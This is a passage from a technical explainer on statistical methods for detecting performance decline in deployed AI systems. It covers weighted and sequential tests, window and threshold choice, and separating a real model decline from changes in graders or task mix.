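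Weighting the parts of an episode can make a decline much easier to detect. Suppose an episode has two parts with independent scores, whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, and deterioration lowers each score by 1 point. The plain total falls by 2 points, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is about 0.2 standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the total falls by 1.01 and its standard deviation is 1.005, so the fall is about one standard deviation. A test on the plain total would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the decline equally well. Even ignoring the second part of every episode would work better than using the plain total. Greenberg and Mannor found this effect in HalfCheetah, where the noisier steps come late in the episode. In some scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes.

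Deterioration may also affect only some of the steps. A partial test designed for this case multiplies the deviations from the normal rewards by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest 90% of the results. Ignoring the highest values keeps a few unusually good steps from hiding a loss elsewhere. For small falls, the partial test is close to optimal.

### Setting the false alarm rate by resampling

Greenberg and Mannor ran their tests several times within each episode, each time on a short and a long stretch of recent data. These stretches overlap, so the results depend strongly on one another, and neither the independent-days calculation nor the Bonferroni correction gives the right false alarm rate. Greenberg and Mannor therefore used simulation to estimate that rate.

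The method uses a block bootstrap, which builds artificial runs by resampling whole episodes from the reference period and so preserves the correlations inside episodes. In each artificial run, it applies every test at every scheduled moment and records the smallest p-value. A p-value is the chance that a system that has not deteriorated would produce a result at least as bad. After many artificial runs, the method sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of them contain a smaller p-value. A system that has not deteriorated then has a 5% chance of an alarm over the whole run, however many tests the run includes.

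Greenberg and Mannor keep the threshold constant throughout the run because a deployed agent has no planned end. In clinical trials, statisticians often prefer a rule that requires extreme evidence early on and less extreme evidence at the end, when most of the data are available. The method can also fail if it uses too few resampled records, which is easy to overlook. If it estimates each p-value from B resampled records, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of sound runs reach that minimum, no real result can be extreme enough to raise an alarm, and the operator has to increase B.

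The method was tested on three simulated tasks, including Pendulum, where the agent keeps a pole pointing upwards, and Humanoid, where it makes a human figure walk without falling.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per monitored run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Test times per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
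| Recent episodes tested | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |

A HalfCheetah run includes 4,000 tests at 2,000 test times. At a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes, continuous operation produces about one false alarm every 1,000 episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor carried out 100 monitored runs for each scenario. Some scenarios left the environment unchanged, while others increased the penalty for movement, added noise to the agent's actions, or altered gravity, mass, pole length or leg size. Every test had a false alarm rate close to 5%, although the rewards were far from normally distributed. The weighted tests detected every increase in the movement penalty on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard test for any change in a set of means, had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain average missed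 the change even when the penalty was three times its original level.

The short and long stretches of data suited declines of different sizes. When the penalty for movement in HalfCheetah rose by 30%, the decline could be detected quickly from 5 episodes, but the effect of a 10% rise was noticeable only over 50. A large reference period mattered less, since 300 reference episodes were enough in HalfCheetah to set the false alarm rate reliably.

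### Where the weighted test fails, and why CUSUM did poorly

In Pendulum, the variance of some steps is up to 100,000 times that of others, so the weighted test depends almost entirely on a few low-variance steps. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, rewards fell overall but rose slightly on the heavily weighted steps, and the basic test failed. The partial test worked despite a similar problem in HalfCheetah under stronger gravity, but not with the extreme weights in Pendulum.

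When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole, average reward rose, but rewards on the heavily weighted steps fell, and the weighted tests raised the alarm. They regard this as an advantage because it reveals small changes before they cause damage. But if deterioration means a fall in expected performance, this was a false alarm. An operator who uses the weighted test should therefore check the plain average before concluding that the system has got worse.

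A mixed test runs the partial test and the plain average side by side and raises an alarm if either result is extreme enough. The paper's main text also includes Hotelling's test in the mix, but the appendix leaves it out. Resampling sets a joint threshold, so running several tests makes each a little less sensitive but doesn't increase the false alarm rate. The mixed test was the only one that coped with every scenario, and it never did much worse than its best component.

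The experiments in which CUSUM did poorly broke the assumptions of the optimality theorem, so their results do not contradict it. Greenberg and Mannor applied CUSUM to averages of 10 to 25 steps, which were strongly correlated. An agent that had not deteriorated could therefore have long runs of low rewards, and the threshold had to be high to keep false alarms at 5%. They also set k half a standard deviation below the normal reward, which suits a drop of a full standard deviation in the reward at every step. If rewards drop by only 0.2 standard deviations, the surplus still grows by 0.3 standard deviations per step on average, and an alarm happens only by chance.

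A fairer comparison would use CUSUM on one weighted total per episode. The episodes are independent, so the totals are too, and the operator could choose k for a plausible fall in the total. Greenberg and Mannor did not include this test in their comparison. It could not raise an alarm in the middle of an episode, an ability they wanted for systems such as self-driving cars.

If a language model only passes or fails each task, an episode of one task has a single result, so weighting has no effect. An operator who runs the same 50 tasks every day can instead treat each day as an episode and each task as a step. A task that the system passes 99% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for one it passes half the time, so if the results are independent it gets about 25 times the weight. A failure on a reliable task is then much stronger evidence of a fault. Tasks that the system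 never failed in the reference period would have an estimated variance of zero and an infinite weight, so the operator has to set a minimum variance.

### Tests that remain valid whenever the operator stops

Resampling requires a long reference period and a fixed schedule of tests, but a newer family of methods requires neither. These methods' guarantees hold at any stopping time, so an operator can check the results as often as they like and act at any moment without invalidating the false alarm rate.

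Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe a general construction based on betting. Suppose a sound system passes at least 60% of its tasks. For each task, a bet against the system multiplies the stake by

L = 1 + λ(0.6 − r),

where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With λ = 5/12, a failure multiplies the stake by 1.25 and a pass by 0.833. If the pass rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so the bet neither gains nor loses on average. If the pass rate has fallen, the bet makes money. (These multipliers are the likelihood ratios for a 50% pass rate against a 60% one, so they suit a fall of that size.)

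The operator adds one new unit to the pot before every task and bets the whole pot:

M(n) = L(n) × (M(n−1) + 1), starting from M(0) = 0.

Two failures followed by a pass take the pot from 0 to 1.25, then 2.81, then 3.18. The operator raises an alarm when the pot reaches 1/α, for instance 10,000.

This controls false alarms because the bets make no profit on average while the system is sound. One unit is paid in per task, so the expected pot at any stopping time is at most the expected number of tasks so far. The pot contains at least 10,000 units at an alarm, so the average number of tasks before a false alarm is at least 10,000, or 200 days at 50 tasks a day. The proof doesn't assume normality or a fixed schedule, and it doesn't need simulation.

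Shin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average delay, which is about 551 tasks, or 11 days, if the pass rate falls to 50%. The continuous approximation gives about 234 tasks, compared with about 213 for a CUSUM with the same false alarm rate, so the guarantee adds only about 21 tasks of delay in this example.

Replacing M + 1 with the larger of M and 1 and taking logarithms gives CUSUM again. The proof then guarantees the false alarm rate only for a threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.2, whereas the continuous formula gives a threshold of about 5.3. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the M + 1 version if the operator cannot work out a lower threshold for CUSUM. If the size of the deterioration is unknown, the operator can run several pots with different values of λ and use their average, which has the same guarantee.

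They demonstrated such a mixture on the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points, and they set the average time to a false alarm at 1,000 games or more, which is over ten regular seasons. The test was set to detect an improvement, and it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

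The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that each task has at least a 60% chance of passing, given everything that has happened so far. If an overloaded server occasionally lowers the pass rate for an hour, the chance of a pass after several failures is below 60%, even though the long-run average is not. The bets then make money when the system is sound. The operator can set the floor lower, which lengthens the delay, or bet once on the average of a block long enough to include both good and bad spells. The floor also has to be below the true healthy rate, so the estimate from the reference period needs a safety margin.

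A *conformal test martingale* avoids the floor by comparing the system only with its own past. The operator ranks each new score among all the scores so far and divides the rank by the number of scores. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, this fractional rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 (with randomization to handle ties and rounding). The operator can bet on low ranks, for example with a multiplier of 1.5 minus the fractional rank, which averages 1. Shin and colleagues show that such bets fit into their construction. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted form for monitoring deployed AI systems.

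After a lasting fall, the low scores gradually become part of the past scores used for ranking, so new low scores no longer rank unusually low and the bets stop making money. An operator who sets the threshold too high may therefore miss the deterioration. Correlated scores, which come in runs of good and bad results, are also a problem because the test assumes that scores are exchangeable.

For some uses, even a rare false alarm is unacceptable. Shin and colleagues describe a version that limits the chance of ever raising one. It starts with one unit of money in total and divides it among bets on all the future dates when deterioration could begin. The later the deterioration begins, the less money is available to bet on it, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the system's age.

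### Testing with few labels, or none

All these tests require knowing whether each answer was right. For many deployed systems, a person has to check each answer, and the operator can afford only a few checks. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a small number of human-checked answers with a larger number that another model marks automatically.

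For each period, they estimate the error rate as

average error on the unchecked answers, as marked by the model + average of (true error − error as marked by the model) on the checked answers.

The second term removes the marking model's bias. If the model misses a tenth of all errors, it misses about a tenth in both groups, and the checked answers show how many to add back. So the estimate is right on average, however poor the marking is. Better marking makes the estimate less noisy, and Zhang and colleagues give the marks more weight when they were more accurate in recent periods.

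They turn these estimates into a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits on the average error rate since deployment that all hold at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the error rate in the reference period by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for the uncertainty in that rate too. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced this kind of monitor in 2022, using only checked answers.

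In the language-model experiment, a small model called Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, and harder questions arrived from period 200. Each period had one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. The average error rate passed the permitted level at period 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about period 500, compared with about 530 for the checked answers alone. Alarms came earlier with a better marking model, at period 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they added increasing random noise to pictures. The error rate passed the permitted level at period 600, and the combined method raised an alarm at about period 760, compared with about 800 for the checked answers alone.

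These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which most operators would find too high. The delays are long partly because the monitor averages over the system's entire history. If a system has been sound for 1,000 days and then loses 10 points, its lifetime average falls by only 1 point in the next 111 days. CUSUM avoids this problem because it discards the surplus from good periods each time it resets to zero. Zhang and colleagues' method also reacts the same way to harder questions as it does to a worse model, and telling the two apart requires paired re-tests of old and new versions.

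Some methods use no checked answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses fields such as healthcare, where correct answers may be expensive to obtain or may not exist until much later. According to the paper, earlier methods, including those that track disagreement between models, need the original training data after deployment and offer no guarantee against alarms over harmless changes. The paper proves that its own method, D3M, which works on unlabelled data, detects harmful changes and seldom reacts to harmless ones, under certain assumptions about how the data change.

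Assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. If a model answers questions about tax and the law changes overnight, many of its answers may become wrong even though the questions and answers stay exactly the same, so no test that looks only at questions and answers can detect the decline. Zhang and colleagues make a related objection to earlier label-free monitors, whose guarantees depend on the model's confidence matching its accuracy, which is hard to verify without labels. In their picture experiment, a label-free monitor from 2025 never raised an alarm. The combined method needed one checked answer per period to avoid the assumption about confidence.

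## How long should the measurement window be, and where should the threshold lie?

Anyone testing a running system must choose how much recent data the test uses and the value at which it raises an alarm. Both choices depend on how large a decline the operator is willing to ignore. A system that drafts advertisements might lose 5 points without anyone minding, while a system that reads X-rays could be seriously affected by a loss of 1 point.

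### From the smallest important decline to the window

Suppose the operator knows the reference mean exactly and the daily scores are independent, with standard deviation s. The average of n days then has a standard deviation of s/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the alarm when this average is more than 1.645 s/√n below the reference mean.

Now let the true mean fall by d. For the test to detect the fall 80% of the time (statisticians call this a power of 80%), the new mean has to be another 0.842 s/√n below the alarm line. So d must equal (1.645 + 0.842) s/√n, which gives

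n = 6.2 (s/d)².

For the system that passes 60% of 50 fresh tasks a day, s is 6.9 points. Detecting a fall of 3 points therefore takes about 33 days. The table gives the window, rounded up to whole days, for other falls and larger daily tests.

| Smallest fall to detect | 50 tasks a day | 200 tasks a day | 500 tasks a day | Tasks in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | about 150 |
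| 5 points | 12 days | 3 days | 2 days | about 590 |
| 3 points | 33 days | 9 days | 4 days | about 1,650 |
| 1 point | 297 days | 75 days | 30 days | about 14,800 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many tasks. If the operator runs four times as many tasks a day, the wait drops to about a quarter. Running the same 50 tasks every day also shortens the window for a 3-point fall to about 9 days, because it removes the noise from differences between tasks, but the result then applies only to those 50 tasks.

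The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it treats the reference mean as known, but the operator has to estimate it. If the reference period has m days, the requirement for a 3-point fall becomes 1/n + 1/m = 1/33. With a reference period of 100 days, the window has to be 49 days instead of 33, and with a reference period of 66 days, it has to be 66 days. With only 30 reference days, no window is long enough to reach 80% power.

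Second, the 5% applies to a single test. Even one test per window, or eleven a year, gives a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the false alarm chance of each test to 0.5% raises the factor in the formula from 6.2 to 11.7, and the window to about 62 days. (CUSUM has no fixed window, but the operator still has to choose the smallest important decline in order to set k.)

### A peak since deployment or a rolling peak

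An operator who tracks drawdown must also decide how far back to look for the peak. Suppose the operator averages the example system's scores by week and compares each week with the best week since deployment. The weekly averages have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Because one lucky week can set a peak that the system never reaches again, the gap between an ordinary week and the peak grows over time even if nothing has changed. It is about 4.5 points after 14 weeks, 5.9 after a year and 7.0 after three years.

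A limit on the maximum drawdown since deployment has to rise with the system's age, because even a sound agent's maximum drawdown tends to grow over time. Landolfi's figures imply that, among sound agents whose surplus gains a tenth of a standard deviation per episode, one in ten has a maximum drawdown of more than 13 standard deviations after 100 episodes. After 500 episodes the median is nearly 14, so a limit still set at 13 would raise false alarms on more than half of these agents.

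With a rolling peak, such as the best score of the last eight weeks, the normal distance below the peak stays at about 3.7 points, however old the system is. But in a slow decline, the peak falls along with the present score. If the true pass rate slips by a quarter of a point a week, it loses 13 points in a year but only 1.75 points within any eight weeks. The typical drawdown grows by only about 1 point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Even a sudden fall disappears from the measure after eight weeks, because the window then contains only weeks after the fall.

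Rolling averages have the same weakness. *MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has run for over six months at a large US retailer. Every four hours, a language model rates the relevance of a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10. One check issues a warning if the latest mean rating is at least 1.5 points below the average of the past 7 days. A second check, for gradual decline, issues a warning if the 7-day average falls 1 point below the 30-day average.

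In a steady decline, the midpoints of those two averages are 11.5 days apart. The gap therefore reaches 1 point only if the rating loses about 2.6 points a month. A system that lost 2 points a month would trigger neither check, although its rating could fall from 7 to 3 in two months. A sudden and lasting fall of 1.2 points would also go unnoticed, because the gap would peak at about 0.9 after a week and then shrink. (These calculations ignore noise. The monitor also tracks the share of recommendations with low ratings, which might reveal the decline.)

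A fixed baseline from the reference period catches such declines, but it becomes outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating baselines and thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates or large shifts in the data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift after deployment. But replacing the baseline every quarter hides small losses that add up, as does comparing each version only with the previous one. It is safer to keep the original baseline as a minimum standard when adding a new one.

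### Running a short and a long window together

A window long enough to detect a small fall is slow to detect a large one. With a 33-day window and 50 tasks a day, the alarm line is 2 points below the reference mean. A sudden fall of 20 points lowers the 33-day average by 0.6 points a day, so the alarm takes three or four days. With a three-day window, the line is 6.6 points below the mean and the same fall lowers the average by 6.7 points on the first day, so the chance of an immediate alarm is about even. But a single test on three days of data detects a 3-point fall only 19% of the time.

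Running both windows gives the operator two chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction gives each window half of the permitted 5%, which moves each alarm line from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. If the windows stay the same length, the power to detect a 3-point fall drops from 80% to 70%. To restore it to 80%, the operator has to lengthen the long window from 33 days to 42. A short window meant to detect 10-point falls has to grow from three days to four.

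This correction is slightly too strict because the windows share data. The joint false alarm rate is about 4.8% for windows of 3 and 33 days, close to the intended 5%, but just under 4% for windows of 20 and 30 days, which share most of their data. Resampling, which Greenberg and Mannor used to set one threshold for their short and long windows, raises the joint rate to 5%. The operator can also divide the 5% unevenly, for example by giving 4% to the short window if sudden failures are the main worry.

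### Choosing the threshold by cost

A false alarm rate of 5% is only a convention. If the operator can put rough costs on a false alarm and on a late one, those costs determine the threshold. Let C be the cost of a needless pause, λ the rate at which real deteriorations occur, and L the loss in each period that a deteriorated system keeps running. For a CUSUM with threshold h,

cost per period ≈ C / (time between false alarms) + λ × L × (detection delay).

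The table uses the earlier CUSUM, in which the healthy and deteriorated means are half a standard deviation apart. A deterioration occurs once per 1,000 periods, and a false pause causes as much loss as 50 periods of deteriorated operation. In the last column, the deterioration is ten times as harmful, but the loss from a pause is the same. All losses are in units of the original loss per period.

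| Threshold h | Periods between false alarms | Delay | Cost per period | Cost if harm is ten times greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 397 | 24 | 0.150 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 1,139 | 32 | 0.076 | 0.364 |
| 12 | 3,171 | 40 | 0.056 | 0.416 |
| 14 | 8,709 | 48 | 0.054 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 23,776 | 56 | 0.058 | 0.562 |

The lowest cost is at a threshold between 13 and 14. If the harm is ten times greater, the best threshold is about 9, where the operator accepts a false alarm every 676 periods in order to shorten the delay to 28 periods. (These figures assume continuous monitoring. For a system that the operator tests once per period, each threshold should be about 1.2 lower.)

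When m is the distance from k to either mean, in standard deviations, the best threshold is approximately

h = ln(4m⁴C/(λL)) / (2m).

The best threshold depends on C, λ and L only through the logarithm of C/(λL), so rough estimates of the three are good enough. An error of a factor of two in any one of them moves the threshold by 1.4 and raises the cost by about 5% at most. Larger errors raise the cost more when they make the threshold too low than when they make it too high. In the original example, a threshold of 8 costs nearly three times as much as the best one, while a threshold of 16 costs less than 10% more.

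Operators often limit the number of alarms because someone has to investigate them. Nesen and colleagues changed the rating model's instructions partly to reduce alerts to a number their reviewers could handle. The *MOSS* results imply that, on about 420 recommendations that people had labelled, alerts fell from about 101 to 85. Real failures among them fell from 58 to 45, but false alerts fell only from 43 to 40. Most of the reduction therefore came from missing real failures, so counting alerts alone would have made the change look better than it was. The results were better for the most common type of recommendation, where the share of alerts that were correct rose from 67% to 76%.

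### Fixing the rule before deployment

An operator who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can justify almost any decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, puts the choice of baseline and threshold in the first stage of monitoring, before data collection. It adds that a written specification can make both choices explicit and reproducible, with a record of each version.

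An alarm threshold can seem to work better than it will in use if it is chosen from the same data used to test it. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in software that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance and reports resistance when a score is above a threshold. The software detected 69% of the resistant samples in the 2026 test data when the researchers chose the threshold from those data, but 49% when they fixed it using data from earlier years.

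Conditions during a reference period before launch may differ from those in use. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of software that outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy. The researchers measured how much clinicians changed each outline. Clinicians tended to make fewer corrections in daily work than in the tests before launch, perhaps because they took extra care during the tests, so the researchers set their limits from live data. A *silent trial* offers live conditions without the risk of live use. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes it as a period in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees. The trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a model predicts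 death within six months, for example, it takes six months to confirm that a patient has survived.

Live data used as a reference may already contain a fault. Suppose the pass rate was down from 60% to 54% for 20 days of a 60-day reference period. The estimated healthy mean is then 58% and the estimated spread is too large, so detecting the 6-point decline afterwards takes about 21 days of data instead of 9.

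A single healthy period can also understate normal variation. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) registered an alarm rule before monitoring a small language model during further training. The thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal, but the rule still raised false alarms in all three healthy test runs. Healthy runs that differed only in random starting conditions were further apart than the noise within one run suggested. One internal measure averaged 814.2 in one run and about 813 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. Measuring each run from its own starting point removed one of the three false alarms. An operator who releases a new version every month has a similar problem, because daily variation within one version is weak evidence of how much healthy versions differ.

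**Seasons and user mix.** If weekends bring harder tasks, a three-day window will look worse every weekend. Windows of whole weeks avoid this, so the 33-day window should become 35. Yearly patterns need a reference period of at least a year or an explicit adjustment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) made an explicit adjustment for age and sex in two chest X-ray systems, using past images from two NHS trusts. It used a baseline set of patients to estimate how often each system reports a given finding for patients of a given age and sex. A CUSUM then added up the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved relative to that expectation. With this adjustment, a hospital that starts to see older patients should not trigger an alarm if age alone explains the extra findings.

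If a tenth of all use loses 20 points, as in the earlier example of idle sessions, the overall score falls by only 2 points, which takes about 75 days to detect with 50 tasks a day. A separate test of that tenth detects the fall in about 8 days, even with only 5 tasks a day. If the operator monitors ten such groups and divides the 5% among them, detection takes about two weeks. One defect that Nesen and colleagues found affected only rarely viewed products in a few categories, and they note that overall click and purchase rates could easily have hidden it.

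An alert also needs a minimum sample size, because small groups produce large differences by chance. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) gives the example of an alert that triggers when accuracy differs by more than 10 points between subgroups. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 85%, this alert would trigger about 16% of the time with 50 cases in each group, but only 0.5% of the time with 200.

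The reference period also needs a minimum number of measurements. Van Acht and colleagues set limits two standard deviations from the mean for every organ with more than ten outlines. They cite advice that reliable limits need 300 measurements, and say that most studies in their field use 30. With ten measurements, the estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about a quarter. If it is too low by that much, limits that should exclude 4.6% of healthy results will exclude about 13%.

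The operator can then run the finished rule on past data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows a strict version of this procedure for long conversations with language models. Its monitor averages the last 10, 20 or 30 scored turns. For each alarm rule, the researchers used only conversations without any change to choose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms within a set limit. In the deteriorating conversations, an alarm counted as a detection only if it came within 33 turns of the change.

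Even a long healthy record is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. If the rule raises no alarm in a year of daily data, the operator can be 95% confident only that false alarms come less often than about once every 120 days. To check a rate of one false alarm in 2,000 days, the operator needs simulation or resampling.

To measure the delay, the operator can inject faults of known size on many dates. For instance, turning one pass in twelve into a failure lowers a 60% pass rate to 55%. Failures chosen at random are spread more evenly than most real ones, so the operator should also try actual faults, such as a missing tool or a weaker model.

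A replay can also show that the operator is monitoring the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and replayed the next six years. The model's ability to rank patients by their chance of admission seemed to improve slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. An alarm on the ranking score would have missed this rise in error, which matters to a hospital planning its beds.

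### Windows and thresholds in published protocols

Few operators publish such rules, and many may not have any. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The table gives four published rules.

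| Protocol | Reference and window | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nesen and colleagues, product recommendations | Latest run against 7 days; 7 days against 30; at least 3 days of history | Mean rating down 1.5 points, or 1 point for the gradual check; critical alerts at 2.5 and 2 points |
| Luis and colleagues, chest X-rays | Baseline cases adjusted for age and sex; CUSUM without a fixed window | Limit set from 5,000 simulated stable runs, with a 5% false alarm rate |
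| van Acht and colleagues, organ outlines | Fixed limits from live data, with more than 10 outlines per organ | One result beyond two standard deviations on three of four measures; nine in a row on one side of the target; or six in a row rising or falling |
| Li and colleagues, antibiotic resistance | Fixed targets; no window or minimum number of cases | Detection rate below 55%, specificity below 90%, accuracy below 85%, or a correlation measure below 0.50 |

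Only Luis and colleagues derived their threshold from a stated false alarm rate, which was 5% for each chart. A system that reports ten findings would need twenty charts, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each finding, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the charts were independent. The test is also designed for large changes, such as a halving of the odds, which would lower a 60% rate to 43%. Because it monitors how often the software reports a finding, it would not detect a change if the software missed some cases and wrongly flagged an equal number of others.

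Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds as initial choices by the operators, and have not yet measured the false alarm rate or the delay. The thresholds may be easier to cross by chance than they look, because recommendations for the same product tend to be good or bad together. In one run, the monitor rated 247 recommendations of products to buy together, and 38.5% had low ratings. If the ratings were independent, that share would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the monitor's warning level, a rise of 15 points, would be almost five standard deviations away. But in a separate comparison by Nesen and colleagues, the margin of error was about twice what independence would give. With a similar margin here, chance alone would cause a warning about once every two weeks.

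The missing window in Li and colleagues' rule matters even more. Their 2026 data contained 75 resistant samples over about seven months, or about eleven a month. The software detected 64% of resistant samples in the monitoring run. If that is its true rate, a hospital that checked each month separately would find a rate below 55% in about 37% of months by chance. Each of these results would trigger immediate retraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are reasoned rather than tested and will need revision.

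The radiotherapy rules have at least had a trial in use. Over six months and 3,093 outlines, van Acht and colleagues' first rule flagged 93 outliers, of which 12 were human errors. The rule of nine in a row reported 16 shifts. Four of them involved the upper arm bone, all after a software upgrade, and clinicians had noticed the same decline in their own work. The other 12 were temporary. If each result is equally likely to be on either side of the target, nine in a row occur by chance about once every 511 results, or six times in 3,093. The software was tested on four measures at once, so a dozen temporary shifts could easily be chance. (Many results were tied at a perfect score, which makes the exact rate hard to calculate.)

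The same alarm can be weaker evidence of a fault when a system is rarely used. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The team used data from before the current calendar year to set limits on the number of weekly runs. Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero because changes elsewhere had stopped images from reaching them. One of the 17 algorithms processes about 8,158 scans a week, so a week without any would be clear evidence of a fault. Another averages 3 a week and, if requests arrive independently, would have an empty week by chance two or three times a year.

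An operator also needs to keep the data long enough to check an alarm. Luis and colleagues' system deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and at one of the two sites the researchers extracted the data too late to repeat the analysis. An operator with a 33-day window who stored data for only 30 days could not recalculate the average that raised the alarm.

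## Has the system got worse, or have its surroundings or the measurement changed?

An alarm shows that scores have fallen by more than chance would explain, but not why. The operator or a supplier may have changed the model, the software that runs it, or the prompts and tools around it. An agent that keeps notes may have filled its memory with misleading ones. Users may be bringing harder tasks, or the people or programs grading the answers may have become stricter. The cause matters because restoring an old model will not fix a drop caused by stricter grading.

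To find the cause, the operator puts one thing back as it was and leaves the rest alone.

| Possible cause | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Model or serving software | Send identical prompts straight to the old and present models, without the product's own prompts and tools. Then run the same model on other hardware or serving software. |
| Prompts and tools | Keep the model and undo the changes to prompts and tools one at a time. |
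| Accumulated memory | Run the same tasks with the present memory, with a copy saved earlier, and with none. |
| Users and tasks | Compare results within each type of task, or use a fixed test set. |
| Graders | Have the present graders mark stored answers from the reference period, mixed with new ones so that they cannot tell which is which. |

It makes sense to check the graders and the tasks first, because re-marking stored answers and regrouping past results require no new runs of the system.

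### When the graders change

A change of graders can also hide an improvement. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on nine aspects, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

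Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average therefore rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations and the raw score by 0.13. B scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered the raw average by 0.34 (43% of 0.79) and accounts for the gap apart from rounding. If the agent had not changed, the raw average would have dropped by about a third of a standard deviation, and an operator might have rolled back a system that had not got worse.

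The adjustment compares reviewers only within a batch, where they are judging the agent over the same few days. Subtracting a single constant for strictness would not have been enough, because B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often (2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for A). The improvement also appears in A's scores alone. But the data would look the same if both reviewers had become more lenient together, and only blind re-marking of old recordings could show whether they had.

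Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch, and that two reviewers score some of the same recordings. They give the same advice for AI graders, and treat each new version of a grading model as a new reviewer.

Replacing one kind of grader with another can have a much larger effect. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the automated tests in a software-repair benchmark with the verdicts of people who maintain the software. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated pass rate. An operator who switched from automated tests to human review would therefore record a huge drawdown on the day of the switch. (The maintainers accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so human review isn't a perfect standard either.)

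### When the tasks change

Suppose a system passes 80% of simple tasks and 50% of complex ones. If a fifth of its tasks are complex, its overall pass rate is 74%. If the share of complex tasks rises to two-fifths, the overall pass rate falls to 68%, even though the system does as well as before on each type. To remove this effect, the operator can calculate the pass rate for each type of task and weight the results by the shares from the reference period.

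Even when nobody has recorded the type of each task, the operator can sometimes limit how much a change in the mix could explain. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the interviewing agent's rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May. Over roughly the same time, interviews for software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of the total. In the most extreme case, every failure in March happened in a software interview, which would put the failure rate for those interviews at about 16%. Raising their share to 27% would then bring the overall rate to 4.4%, so the change in jobs can explain less than half of the rise. (This assumes that the reviewed interviews had the same mix of jobs as the firm's records.)

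A fixed test set avoids the problem because users cannot change it. If scores on users' tasks fall while scores on the test set stay level, the users' tasks have probably changed. The system may also have got worse at a kind of task that the test set lacks, so the operator should check which types of users' tasks account for the fall.

### Running old and new versions on the same items

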